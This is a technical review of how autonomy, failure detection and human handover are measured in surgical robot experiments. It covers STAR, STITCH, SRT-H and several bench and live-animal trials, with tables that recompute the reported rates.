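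| Rule | Handovers | Needed | Unnecessary | Missed failures | Successes without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot always continues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 19 |
| Position threshold | 23 | 19 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Rotation threshold | 27 | 19 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| Either threshold | 29 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The rates are fractions of all 40 trials. The last column shows the expected failure rate if the robot had chosen the same number of trials at random and handed them over to a person who never failed.

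| Rule | Autonomy rate | Autonomous success rate | Failure rate | Failure rate, random handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot always continues | 100% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Position threshold | 42.5% | 37.5% | 5% | 22% |
| Rotation threshold | 32.5% | 27.5% | 5% | 17% |
| Either threshold | 27.5% | 25% | 2.5% | 14% |

Besides the 78.9% discussed earlier for the position threshold, Thompson and colleagues report 57.9% for rotation and 52.6% for both together. All three are percentages of the 19 trials that needed no help, so they are about twice the autonomous success rates in the table.

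The position threshold was better than the rotation threshold on these trials, with the same number of failures and four fewer handovers. Using both thresholds is harder to judge, because it prevented one more failure than the position threshold alone but required six more handovers.

Most of the reduction in failures would have happened with random handovers. The position threshold cut failures from 21 to 2. Handing over 23 trials at random would have cut them to about 9, so the detector accounts for roughly 7 of the 19 failures avoided. The detector also let the robot complete more trials successfully by itself, 15 compared with about 8 under random handovers. In the STAR experiment, random requests would have produced a smaller part of the improvement, mainly because the robot asked for help on only a quarter of the stitches.

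The person made no errors in any of the handed-over trials, which was likely given how the targets were made. An operator had created each target by using the same robot to move the tissue into that shape, then reset it, so a person could reach every target. A surgeon who takes over during an operation has no guarantee that the target is reachable, and these trials could not include steps that both the surgeon and the robot find hard.

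The results also depend on the mix of trials. The robot would have failed about half of them, far more than anyone would accept in an operation. Suppose the position threshold kept the same error rates, missing 2 of 21 failures and stopping 4 of 19 good trials, but the robot would fail only 50 of 1,000 manipulations. It would hand over about 245, about 200 of them unnecessarily, and about five failures would still get through. A surgeon would soon learn that about four in five requests were unnecessary.

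The error rates are uncertain. With 2 misses among 21 failures, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 3% to 29%. The check also ran only once, after the first movement, so this version of it would not detect tissue slipping from the gripper halfway through.

### The same thresholds with two arms

The thresholds worked at least as well on beef as on chicken. The position threshold correctly classified 18 of 20 beef trials, compared with 16 of 20 on chicken. But when Thompson and colleagues applied the same thresholds to a two-arm task, the position threshold stopped far too many good trials.

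In this task, a person controlled the left arm throughout and the network controlled the right arm. If a threshold was crossed, the person also took over the right arm. In ten trials, the position threshold triggered seven requests for help, only one of which was necessary. The rotation threshold triggered one request, which was necessary. No trial failed under either threshold.

The score that did better in the earlier 40 trials was the worse choice for this task. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the position threshold would need recalibrating. The robot needed help in only one of the ten trials, so the trials provide almost no evidence of how often either threshold would miss a failure with two arms.

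A person moved the left arm in every trial, so the autonomy rate for the whole task was zero. For the right arm alone, it was 30% with the position threshold and 90% with the rotation threshold.

### Detectors tested without a handover

Several later projects developed uncertainty signals for surgical robots but did not have a person act on them. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* uses an ensemble of *diffusion policies*, networks that start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of movements. The networks learned from about 100 demonstrations to insert a needle into a simulated suturing pad. A program with access to the needle's true position generated the demonstrations.

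The engineers recorded how much the networks disagreed in familiar situations, then used a statistical test to flag disagreement that did not fit this pattern. In the experiments, the robot carried on after a flag instead of returning control to the surgeon, so the engineers could see what it would do. The results therefore show when flags appeared, but not how many failures a handover would have prevented.

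The timing of the flags varied widely. When the simulated robot dropped the needle at time step 8, the flag appeared at step 30. The pad or the gripper hid most of the needle from the camera, so the images changed little when it fell. A camera in an unfamiliar position triggered flags throughout. If the pad moved before the needle entered it, the robot often followed the pad without raising a flag, because the demonstrations had included many pad positions.

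Moving the pad after insertion raised the networks' disagreement, but the robot still tried to correct its movement and complete the insertion. This case is difficult for any handover rule because the flag correctly indicated that the situation was new to the networks, yet the robot may still succeed in a new situation. If its corrections usually work, handing over every unfamiliar case wastes much of its ability to adapt.

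The same project added a second safeguard that does not involve asking for help. Once a stitch has begun, a *control barrier function* limits the tool's velocity to keep it inside an ellipsoid around the wound, since leaving that region could pull the needle out and tear tissue. Because of technical problems with the simulator, the engineers could only apply the limit to a recorded run. Such a limit could reduce the harm from a missed failure, though it would not make failures less frequent.

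#### Watching the result instead of the networks

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors, including one adapted from Thompson and colleagues, on the same recorded attempts. The four tasks were picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube) on a real da Vinci Research Kit. Eighty attempts succeeded and 320 failed. The robot produced 90 of the failures by itself, and the experimenters provoked the other 230, for example by opening the gripper, moving the tissue or freezing the camera image.

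Their own detector uses a network trained only on successful demonstrations. The network takes recent camera images and the commands sent to the arm, and models what the camera should see four time steps later. The detector's score is high when what the camera sees is improbable under that model. The threshold is the highest score from 19 successful runs, so by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, a new successful run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. This limits unnecessary handovers but does not guarantee a limit on missed failures.

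With a camera at the robot's wrist, the detector caught 306 of the 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in 2 of the 80 successes. It caught 46.2% of the failures with a fixed camera. The wrist-camera version caught 83.4% without the information about commands. The signal adapted from Thompson and colleagues, which tracked changes in disagreement among three networks, caught 103 failures (32.2%) and also raised two false alarms.

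The breakdown by type of failure helps to explain the gap. The disagreement signal caught 19 of 20 dropped needles but none of the 20 needles that slipped in the gripper and none of the 10 camera freezes. If the networks propose similar movements after something has gone wrong, the disagreement score stays low. The wrist-camera detector, which compares the expected result with the actual one, caught all 20 slipping needles and 9 of the 10 camera freezes.

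Thompson and colleagues caught 19 of 21 failures with a position threshold that also stopped 21% of the good trials, while Huang and colleagues allowed the adapted signal to stop only 2.5%. The tasks, the networks and the timing of the check also differed, so the adapted signal's 32.2% detection rate should not be read as a failed replication. The provoked failures also put the adapted signal at a disadvantage. It caught 48 of the 90 failures that the robot produced by itself (53%), but only 55 of the 230 provoked ones (24%). The wrist-camera detector showed the opposite pattern, catching 88% of the robot's own failures and 99% of the provoked ones.

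Huang and colleagues did not carry out handovers, but their counts allow a rough estimate of the results. In separate runs without provoked faults, the robot succeeded in 50% of needle pickups, 75% of ring placements, all tissue retractions and 70% of shunt insertions. The estimate assumes that the robot attempts the four tasks equally often, that each detector performs as it did on the robot's own failures, and that a surgeon rescues every attempt that triggers an alarm.

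| Detector | Handovers | Failure rate | Autonomous success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 74% |
| Adapted disagreement signal | 15% | 13% | 72% |
| Wrist-camera detector | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The robot succeeds on its own equally often with either detector, but one detector misses four times as many failures as the other. Reporting only the autonomous success rate would make the detectors look equivalent.

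The assumption that a surgeon can rescue every flagged attempt is optimistic. On average, the wrist-camera detector raised its alarm 0.98 seconds after the failure began, when the needle may already have fallen onto the tissue. Thompson and colleagues' check came before most of the manipulation, so the person could prevent the failure, whereas here the surgeon would have to repair it. A needle dropped on a synthetic pad is easy to pick up, but the same delay after a misplaced cut would be more serious.

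#### From simulation to a printed vein

The largest drop from simulated to physical performance was in a catheter robot. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a robot that steers a guidewire and catheter through the veins of the head, along a route that doctors use to implant electrodes near the brain's motor area. They divided the route into a winding first part and an easier second part. They trained the robot in simulation on one patient's veins, randomly varying their length, width and angle, and tested it on those veins and on a second patient's.

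A separate network estimated the chance that the attempt would fail within the next 20 control steps. Unlike the detector of Huang and colleagues, it was trained on both successful and failed attempts. In 1,000 simulated attempts, it predicted all but one of the failures, typically about three seconds in advance. False alarms occurred in 0.8% to 6.7% of successful attempts, depending on the veins and the part of the route.

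The hardest condition was the first part of the route in the second patient's veins, where the robot succeeded in only 105 of 250 attempts. The network warned of 144 of the 145 failures and gave false alarms in 7 of the successes. If a doctor had taken over at every warning and always succeeded, the failure rate would have fallen from 58% to 0.4%, and the robot would have completed 39% of attempts by itself. On these figures, a robot that often fails in unfamiliar anatomy could still be safe.

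Part of the network's success may come from tracking how long an attempt had lasted. Its inputs included a measure of how far the attempt had progressed. Successful simulated attempts took 10 to 13 seconds on average, and the limit was about 60 seconds. If the measure reflects elapsed time and many failures were attempts that ran out of time, a detector that used only elapsed time could have predicted them almost as well. Comparing the network with such a detector would show whether this is the case.

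The experimenters then tested the robot in 3D-printed models of the same veins, using X-ray images for guidance. The robot succeeded in 14 of 20 runs. Estimated risk rose before the failures, as it had in simulation, but it also rose in successful runs. In successful runs on the first part of the route, the average estimate was above the 50% warning level for much of the later portion. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that differences in movement, timing or image tracking made the network's estimates less reliable. Physical runs were much slower than simulated ones, with average times for successful runs between 85 and 188 seconds. Friction against the rigid plastic also stopped the guidewire in ways that the simulator had not reproduced.

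The score was still somewhat informative, but it was no longer calibrated. A doctor using the 50% threshold would have received warnings during many runs that were going well. Recalibrating the score would require data from physical failures, and these 20 runs included only six.

The robot also pulled the guidewire back automatically if the estimated risk stayed above 80% for six control steps. It retreated for ten steps and then tried again. No person was involved, so an attempt that succeeded after a retreat would still count towards the autonomous success rate. Robertshaw and colleagues ran no matching trials with the automatic retreat switched off, and they warn that pulling back could prolong a procedure, rub the vessel wall repeatedly or interrupt an attempt that was about to recover.

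## Bench experiments in which people step in or stay out

Some bench robots do not predict their own failures. They continue until they finish or get stuck, and the experimenters decide in advance whether a person may help. These robots never hand over a step they would have completed, but they also make every error that a good detector might have prevented. How the experimenters count repairs determines whether those errors appear in the published failure rate.

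### STITCH: freeing a stuck robot

In *STITCH 2.0*, Hari, Chen and colleagues (2025) programmed a da Vinci Research Kit to close a straight wound in a soft practice pad with six stitches in a row. For each stitch, the robot pushed the needle through, swept the thread out of the way, pulled the needle out, tightened the thread and passed the needle back to the first gripper. A supervisor stepped in only when the robot could not go on, for example to untangle the thread, straighten the needle or replace a dropped one. This help counts as a correction because the robot then continued.

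The results cover 15 wounds, with up to zero, one or two corrections allowed on each.

| Corrections allowed per wound | Mean stitches, out of 6 | Single-stitch success | Wound closure | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.87 | 86.9% | 74.4% | 11 |
| 1 | 5.53 | 92.2% | 87.8% | 5 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The paper does not give the number of wounds that the robot finished alone, but the table suggests that it finished four of 15. Without help, an error ends the attempt on a wound, so the 11 errors mean that 11 wounds were left unfinished. The mean and standard deviation of stitches per wound (4.87 ± 0.83) are consistent with this, because four wounds with six stitches, five with five and six with four would give exactly those values.

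The number of corrections is less certain. The three rows seem to cover the same 15 wounds, since they have the same needle-tracking score. If so, 11 wounds needed a first correction. The second row lists five errors, which suggests that five wounds needed a second correction, for a total of 16. However, the mean and standard deviation in that row (5.53 ± 0.52) fit seven unfinished wounds better than five, which would make the total 18.

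| Corrections allowed per wound | Finished without help (inferred) | Left unfinished (inferred) | Corrections used (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 0 |
| 1 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 5 to 7 of 15 (33–47%) | 11 |
| 2 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 0 of 15 | 16 to 18 |

With two corrections allowed, the failure rate per wound was zero and the autonomous success rate was about 27%. The robot did much better per stitch, sewing at least 80% of the 90 stitches by itself, since the 18 corrections could affect at most 18 of them.

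In the first table, the single-stitch success rate rises from 86.9% to 100% because failures are counted differently in the two rates. The robot did not get better at sewing. Without help, it made 73 good stitches and 11 errors that ended work on a wound, so its rate was 73 out of 84. The 100% is 90 out of 90, which excludes every failed attempt that a person repaired. Including those 16 to 18 failures gives 90 successes in 106 to 108 attempts, or about 84%, close to the rate without help.

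#### What the first version needed

How much help a robot needs depends on how well it works, as an earlier robot from the same laboratory shows. Hari, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *STITCH*, also tested their robot on 15 wounds. Without help, it averaged 2.93 stitches per wound and never finished one. With up to two interventions per wound, it averaged 4.47 stitches and finished three of the 15 wounds (20%). It averaged 2.25 stitches between interventions.

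In that experiment, the robot itself could request help. The surgeon then made one recovery motion to restore a safe configuration and immediately returned control. The surgeon was still correcting an error after it happened, unlike in the handovers in the STAR and tissue-pulling experiments.

The 2024 paper lists 28 errors in the runs with help, but the 2025 paper lists 13 for what it presents as the same condition. The lower figure is close to the 12 wounds left unfinished, so it may exclude errors that the surgeon repaired.

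The 2025 robot sewed an average of 4.87 stitches with no help, more than the 4.47 its predecessor averaged with two interventions. Most of the gain came from better thread handling and better needle tracking, which estimated the needle's position correctly 97.56% of the time, up from 42%. When Hari and colleagues removed the new thread movements, the average fell to 2.87 stitches. These improvements reduced both failures and the need for help, as STAR's improved planner did.

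The robot was still slow, taking about 100 seconds per stitch, while Hari and colleagues estimate that a surgeon needs five to ten seconds. Someone would therefore have to watch for ten minutes and step in about once per wound, to save a minute or less of sewing. That is reasonable on a practice pad, as a way to learn how the robot fails, but it would not be worthwhile in an operating room.

### When the surgeon may nudge the thread

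The STITCH experimenters had a rule for what counted as help, but when a surgeon and a robot work closely together, the surgeon may help so slightly that nobody records it.

In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an inexpensive robot arm for one of a surgical assistant's jobs. When a surgeon closes a wound with one continuous thread, the assistant catches the loose end after each stitch and holds it taut so that the last stitch doesn't slacken. Wang and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network on 160 demonstrations of this movement and tested them in two ways.

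In the first test, a person held the thread still, and the robot had to find and grasp it without intervention. Over 20 attempts each, the four networks succeeded 50%, 65%, 65% and 75% of the time. The best network failed five times, four of them because the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it.

In the second test, that network worked with a surgeon sewing a silicone pad. They completed five rounds of five stitches. The surgeon could shift the thread by a few millimetres to meet the gripper, as people do for a human assistant, as long as this didn't slow the work. An attempt counted as a robot failure only if the surgeon had to stop or present the thread again.

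| Test of the best network | Help that did not count | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Thread held still, per attempt | None allowed | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Live sewing, per stitch | Small nudges | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Live sewing, per round of five | Small nudges | 2 of 5 (40%) |

If the robot aimed equally well in both tests, it would have missed about six of the 25 live stitches without the nudges. It failed on two, so the surgeon may have prevented about four failures. This is a guess, because nobody counted the nudges and the tests differed in other ways. The samples are also so small that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

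The second test changed the definition of failure as well as the amount of help. It counted large interventions as failures and ignored small ones, so a single number represented both how often the robot failed and how often it needed a person. That number is useful to a surgeon who wants to know how often the robot will interrupt the work, and Wang and colleagues argue reasonably that a near miss in the strict test can be good enough in practice. But the autonomy rate could be anywhere from zero to 92%, depending on how many stitches involved a small intervention. The same robot would also look more reliable with a more accommodating surgeon.

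One remedy is to score trials with minor human help separately. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that has one attempt to take over a retractor, an instrument that holds tissue aside, while a surgeon is still holding it. A trial counts as "held" if the robot secures the retractor and the tissue stays in place with no repositioning, but only as "grasped" if the robot secures the retractor without preserving the surgeon's view of the tissue. A similar middle category for nudged threads would have shown how much of the 92% the robot achieved alone.

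### Robots that retry by themselves

A robot may also correct its own mistakes. These self-corrections don't lower the autonomous success rate, but they are worth counting separately because every retry takes time and may involve handling the tissue again. A robot that often needs a second try is also more likely to make an error it cannot undo.

*LEAF* (2026), a study of general-purpose robots, distinguishes four outcomes: clean success, recovery from an error within the first attempt, success only on a later attempt, and failure on every attempt. The main score combines the first two. Success on a later attempt goes into a secondary score because it comes after a reset of the scene. This distinction would matter even more in surgery, where the patient can't be returned to the starting state for another attempt.

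A sponge-counting robot shows how much retrying can help an unreliable machine. Surgical teams count sponges before closing a wound so that none is left inside the patient. *SurgeCount* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that separates three tangled sponges and puts them one at a time into numbered slots. (This is a different Kim from the first author of the SRT-H paper.) After each movement, a vision-language model checks the camera images and chooses the next action. If the robot has missed the sponge, it opens the gripper, returns to its starting position and tries again.

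The robot grasped a sponge by its visible marker thread on 53.6% of attempts. When one arm first had to lift the pile to expose the thread, the other arm grasped the thread on only 32.7% of attempts. At the higher rate, with one try per sponge, the robot would have picked up all three sponges about 15% of the time. With an average of 4.3 retries per trial, it completed 12 of 20 procedures (60%). The best of four competing systems, which had the same training data but no such checks, completed 3 of 20.

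Retries help only with errors the software detects. The robot completed all 50 placement movements but filled only 47 slots correctly, because a slot did not count if it held two sponges or was filled out of order. The vision-language model misjudged the result of a movement in 1.7% of cases. When Kim and colleagues gave it shorter instructions with less detail about checking and recovery, it misjudged 10.6%, and the robot completed only five of 20 procedures. A robot that corrects itself therefore needs a failure detector as much as one that hands over to a person, but it can check after the movement, provided the error is harmless.

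### SRT-H: eight gallbladders without an intervention

SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut the duct and artery on all eight pig gallbladders, relies on self-correction too. Kim and colleagues prepared it for mistakes by putting the arms in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recording how a person corrected them. During the operation, the upper layer of the software examines recent endoscope images every three seconds and decides whether the arms should continue with the current step or follow a corrective instruction, such as moving one gripper to the left.

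*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that this layer was 95% accurate at judging whether a correction was needed but only 70% accurate at choosing the correction. The software could issue a new instruction three seconds later, so a wrong choice did not necessarily ruin the step.

ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation with Zero Help from Humans* reports that the robot corrected itself an average of six times per procedure, or about 48 times over the eight gallbladders. Each procedure had 17 steps, for a total of 136, so as many as 35% of the steps may have included a correction. The share is lower if some steps included several. The robot often erred and recovered while achieving its perfect result, but it might not be able to recover from all such errors in a living patient.

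Axel Krieger, who led both this project and STAR, told Science Friday in July 2025 that a supervising surgeon could have stopped the robot and taken over at any time, but never needed to. If each complete clipping-and-cutting phase counts as one trial, the autonomy rate was therefore 100% and the failure rate was zero. Eight trials is a small sample, and a robot that fails on one gallbladder in ten would still complete eight in a row 43% of the time.

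#### The help that did not count

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that people still had to load new clips and swap the clip applier for the scissors during the runs, while the robot paused. In describing the training data in *ImitateCholec*, Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the sequence of steps as one grasp, then three clips and a cut on each of two tubes, with a return to the starting position after every clip and cut. This implies seven pauses to load a clip or change the instrument before the last cut.

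A nurse gives a human surgeon the same help, so it is defensible to leave these pauses out of the intervention count. If they counted, the autonomy rate per gallbladder would be zero, as with the keypresses in the rabbit appendectomies. A report can avoid the ambiguity by listing the routine help and saying that it is excluded.

#### The part of the operation

The test began after one of the harder parts of gallbladder removal. Before recording the training data, people had to dissect the tissue around the duct and artery until both were clearly visible. A third robot arm then held the gallbladder still. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the specimens because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct.

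These details describe the training specimens. If the eight test gallbladders were prepared and selected the same way, the 100% applies to normal anatomy that a person had already exposed. Excluding difficult specimens keeps them from counting as failures, as handing them to a surgeon would, but it also removes them from the total number of cases. If a tenth of patients had such anatomy and the robot handed all of them over, its autonomy rate would be at most 90%.

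In a preliminary comparison, the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved its instruments more smoothly and over less distance. The experimenters used modified instruments that imitated clipping and cutting without closing a clip or severing anything, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same tissue.

### SARTRES: autonomy measured in data

*SARTRES* (Rahman, Balakuntala and colleagues, 2021), an early project, reported a number for autonomy beside its success rate, but the number measured something other than autonomy. The system was meant to let surgeons operate over poor communication links, for instance on a battlefield. The surgeon works with a simulated robot. Software recognises which of seven basic movements the surgeon is making, such as approaching or lifting an object, and sends a short command to the distant robot, which carries out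 the movement using its own cameras.

Rahman and colleagues defined the degree of autonomy by comparing the amount of data in these commands with the amount in a full recording of the surgeon's motion, after compressing both:

degree of autonomy = 1 − data in the commands / data in the full recording

The average over three robot datasets was 99.33%. In 76 trials of a training exercise in moving small objects between pegs, the system completed the whole task 53.9% of the time.

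The 99.33% degree of autonomy measures how much the system reduces the amount of data sent, which was the purpose of the project. It does not mean that the robot needs a person for less than 1% of its work, because the surgeon performs every movement in the simulation. It is also a poor measure of failure, because a wrong command is as short as a right one, so a robot that failed every trial could still score 99%.

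Rahman and colleagues recognised this problem and required that compared systems have similar success. They reported the 99.33% at a failure rate of 2% per movement, but that 2% applies when the robot receives the correct commands. At that rate, seven movements in a row would succeed about 87% of the time (0.98^7), close to the measured 86.6%. The recognition software identified all seven movements correctly in only 63.2% of trials, and success dropped to 53.9% when the robot followed its commands.

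For future work, the researchers suggested withholding movements that the software had recognised with low confidence, which would prevent some errors, and letting the surgeon see the scene in order to recover from failures. Both changes would require more from the surgeon, but the data-based score would hardly reflect the extra work.

### Rescue after failure and handover before it

Unlike experiments with handover, experiments with rescue let the robot attempt the doubtful steps without interruption, so they show how often it fails when left alone. Engineers need this figure to judge a detector. Recordings of the failures are also useful. If someone had saved an uncertainty score before each of the 16 to 18 errors in STITCH 2.0, the ranking argument from conformal prediction could have supported a limit of about 6% on missed failures under the same conditions.

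A rescue does not establish whether anyone could have foreseen the failure. The most common error in STITCH 2.0 occurred when the needle entered the pad. Hari and colleagues attribute it to gripper inaccuracies of less than a millimetre, which sometimes put the needle tip at the wrong height even though the software had located the needle accurately. A detector that relied on needle-tracking confidence could have missed the error.

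A successful rescue also shows only that the damage could be repaired in the test material. A supervisor can pull a misplaced needle out of a practice pad and let the robot try again, but in bowel the first attempt would leave a hole. A missed thread or sponge delays the robot by only a few seconds, so bench tests of those tasks are closer to a rescue in an operating room.

A rough calculation shows what a handover rule might have changed in STITCH 2.0. Suppose the robot would fail 18 of 90 stitches, and its detector had the same error rates as the position threshold that Thompson and colleagues tested on chicken and beef, which caught 19 of 21 failures and stopped 4 of 19 good trials. The detector would then catch about 16 of the 18 failures and stop about 15 of the 72 good stitches. No one has tested such a detector on this robot, so these numbers are only illustrative.

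| Policy | Failed stitches | Handovers | Repairs | All interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue after failure | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Handover before failure | about 2 | about 31 | about 2 | about 33 |

The detector would prevent about 16 failed stitches but add about 15 interventions, roughly one for each failure avoided. The two policies are about equally good on a practice pad, where a failed stitch does little harm beyond the interruption needed to repair it. In tissue that a stray needle can tear, handing doubtful stitches to the surgeon first would be much better, provided the surgeon sews them well.

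## Trials in live animals

Live tissue moves with every breath, bleeds and swells when handled, and has to hold together for days after surgery. Experimenters therefore measure healing as well as the robot's movements in live trials. They also tend to give the surgeon more to do than in bench tests, so the autonomy rate in a live animal partly reflects how cautious the supervisors were.

### STAR in 2016

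The first live trials of STAR were open operations on pigs. The robot stitched the two ends of a cut intestine back together, a join called an *anastomosis*. Fixtures held the intestine still outside the body, and an operator monitored every part of every stitch.

Strickland's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reports that people helped in about 40% of trials, for instance by holding the thread. Other articles say the robot worked alone 60% of the time, but they differ on what the percentage refers to. Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine* gives it as 60% of "the experiment", Popular Science's *Autonomous Robot Performs Successful Surgery On Living Pig* as 60% of surgeries, and Physics Today's *Surgical robot performs first autonomous procedure* (2016) as about 60% of the time.

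The 60% figure most likely refers to stitches. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the STAR group, reports that 57.8% of sutures in the 2016 experiments were completed with no adjustment. Those experiments used both living pigs and inanimate pig tissue, according to Children's National's *Supervised autonomous in vivo robotic surgery on soft tissues is feasible*. The 57.8% does not separate the two, so it is not a rate for live animals. The 60% also cannot be a share of the live operations, because Physics Today counted four piglets, and no whole number out of four gives 60%.

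The autonomy rate can be much lower per surgery than per stitch. If 57.8% of stitches need no help and the stitches are independent, a join of 20 stitches would need no help about once in 58,000 attempts.

The STAR engineers argued that human help did not undermine their claim of autonomy, because surgeons in a real operating room would also supervise the robot and share tasks with it. This is a good defence of their own term, "supervised autonomy". Peter Kim, a surgeon on the team, went further and insisted that the robot could have done the suturing without intervention. He compared the team to parents with a child about to walk. If he was right, many of the interventions were unnecessary, but showing this would require stitches that nobody adjusted.

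Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington who was not involved in the work, called it a breakthrough. But he pointed out to Strickland that people had placed the fluorescent tags the robot needed to find the tissue. He also noted that surgeons often join bowel with staplers, which take seconds.

### STAR in 2022: keyhole surgery

In the 2022 trials, the robot worked through ports in the abdominal wall. Temporary stitches suspended the bowel inside the abdomen, where it moved as the animal breathed. A neural network tracked markers on the tissue to find the pause at the end of each breath. The tissue stayed still for about 1.1 seconds during each pause, and the needle took half a second to pass through it.

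The software proposed two suture plans, one with even spacing and one with extra stitches at the corners, and the operator chose between them. After each stitch, the robot took a new image. If any marker had moved more than 3 mm, which is over half the width of the tool's jaw, the software prompted the operator to start a new plan. Otherwise, it suggested keeping the old one.

This prompt resembles a handover because it brings in a person when a threshold is crossed, but the threshold is for tissue movement, not the robot's chance of failing. The operator had to notice a missed stitch, shift the tool slightly and have the robot repeat it. The STAR version that predicted its own bad stitches had sewn only synthetic tissue.

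Saeidi and colleagues added more steps for the human operator in the live pig trials. The operator fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and approved each firing of the needle. The robot also moved more slowly and offered fewer plans. In the rates below, these steps count as normal operation.

Even with the extra supervision, the robot needed more corrections in pigs than on synthetic bowel. It placed 57 of 86 stitches (66%) correctly at the first attempt in the four pigs, compared with 98 of 118 (83%) on synthetic bowel. The paper's figure of "more than 83%" of the suturing completed autonomously therefore applies to the synthetic tissue. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the extra corrections to problems of live surgery, including swollen tissue that did not fit in the jaw, gas leaking from the inflated abdomen, and a tool that bent under pressure from the port. The approval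 step may also have contributed, since an operator who has to approve every stitch may adjust some that would have been good enough.

| Operation | Stitches | Stitches adjusted | Leak pressure after one week (psi) | Weight change (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, pig 1 | 24 | 4 (17%) | 0.23 | +3.7 |
| STAR, pig 2 | 17 | 7 (41%) | 0.12 | +1.9 |
| STAR, pig 3 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 1.2 or more | −1.8 |
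| STAR, pig 4 | 21 | 7 (33%) | 1.2 or more | −1.7 |
| Surgeon, pig 5 | 21 | 9 (43%) | 1.2 or more | +2.0 |

Every join needed at least four corrections, so the autonomy rate was 66% per stitch but zero per join. The failure rate per join depends on how much pressure a join must withstand. All five pigs survived the week, and tissue samples showed no observable difference in healing. But two of the robot's four joins leaked at a fifth or less of the highest pressure tested, which the surgeon's join withstood. If joins had to withstand that highest pressure, the robot's failure rate would be 50%.

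Saeidi and colleagues report an average leak pressure of 0.69 psi and conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on leaks. The average doesn't show that two joins were strong and two were weak. It is also a minimum, because the testers stopped raising the pressure at 1.2 psi to preserve the tissue.

The pig with the fewest corrections had one of the two weak joins, and the pig with the most corrections had a strong one. Four animals are too few to establish a pattern, but the autonomy rate per stitch clearly could not replace testing the join. Survival and weight could not replace it either, since both pigs with weak joins gained weight.

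#### The comparison with surgeons

When the team announced these results, Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance* quoted Axel Krieger as saying that the robot had operated on four animals with "significantly better results than humans". The evidence for better results comes mainly from synthetic bowel, on which STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than four surgeons did with either hand-held keyhole instruments or a da Vinci. STAR averaged 0.17 repeat attempts per stitch, compared with 0.44 for the da Vinci and 1.03 for hand-held instruments. It took 55 minutes on average, compared with 32 for the da Vinci and 51 for hand-held instruments.

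In live animals, Saeidi and colleagues compared the robot with one operation by one surgeon. They limited the controls for ethical reasons, and the hospital allowed its da Vinci to be used only on human patients. The surgeon repositioned the needle on 43% of stitches and the robot on 34%, but chance could easily produce that difference with so few stitches. The surgeon finished in 26 minutes, while the robot averaged 62.

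A surgeon who withdraws a needle and tries again is correcting an error without help, whereas each of the robot's 29 corrections needed a person. The two rates of repeat attempts can be compared as measures of tissue damage, but not of independence.

### Appendectomies in four live rabbits

STAR's engineers wrote rules for planning and placing stitches. To remove rabbits' appendixes, Yee and colleagues instead used a neural network, called a *policy*, that learned from 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four live rabbits. They tested it on four other live rabbits in a single day.

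The surgeon still had a good deal to do:

- place the instruments inside the animal
- compare the starting positions with those in the recordings
- pass control to the policy
- press a key to signal each phase
- stay ready to take control back

The phase-recognition software that the keypresses replaced agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of control steps. The check of the starting positions did not require every measurement to be within the range of the recordings. In two of the three completed operations, only four of six were, and the policy still succeeded.

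In those three rabbits, the policy grasped and lifted the appendix and cut it with an electrically heated instrument, without the surgeon touching the controls for the arms. This took 15 to 34 seconds per animal. The cutting jaw was closed in all 108 measurements taken while the current was on. The instruments must pivot around the point where they enter the abdomen to avoid pulling on its wall. They strayed from that point by at most 0.84 mm, and the software would have aborted at 5 mm. Every reading above 5 mm that day came while a person was steering.

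In the fourth rabbit, the left arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon passed control to the policy. A guard that keeps the joints within their mechanical limits stopped the arm before any of the policy's commands affected tissue, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the stop to the controller, not the policy.

### How to count a safe stop

The operation on the fourth rabbit could count as having an intervention, a failure, both or neither. The table shows the rates per operation for each choice, with the keypresses counted as part of normal use.

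| How the fourth rabbit counts | Autonomy rate | Autonomous success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention, because the surgeon finished the operation | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Failure, because the robot's attempt ended at the stop | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Both intervention and failure | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Excluded, because the policy never acted | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Counting the stop only as a failure absurdly gives the robot full credit for autonomy in an operation that the surgeon performed, because it treats the attempt as over before the surgeon steps in.

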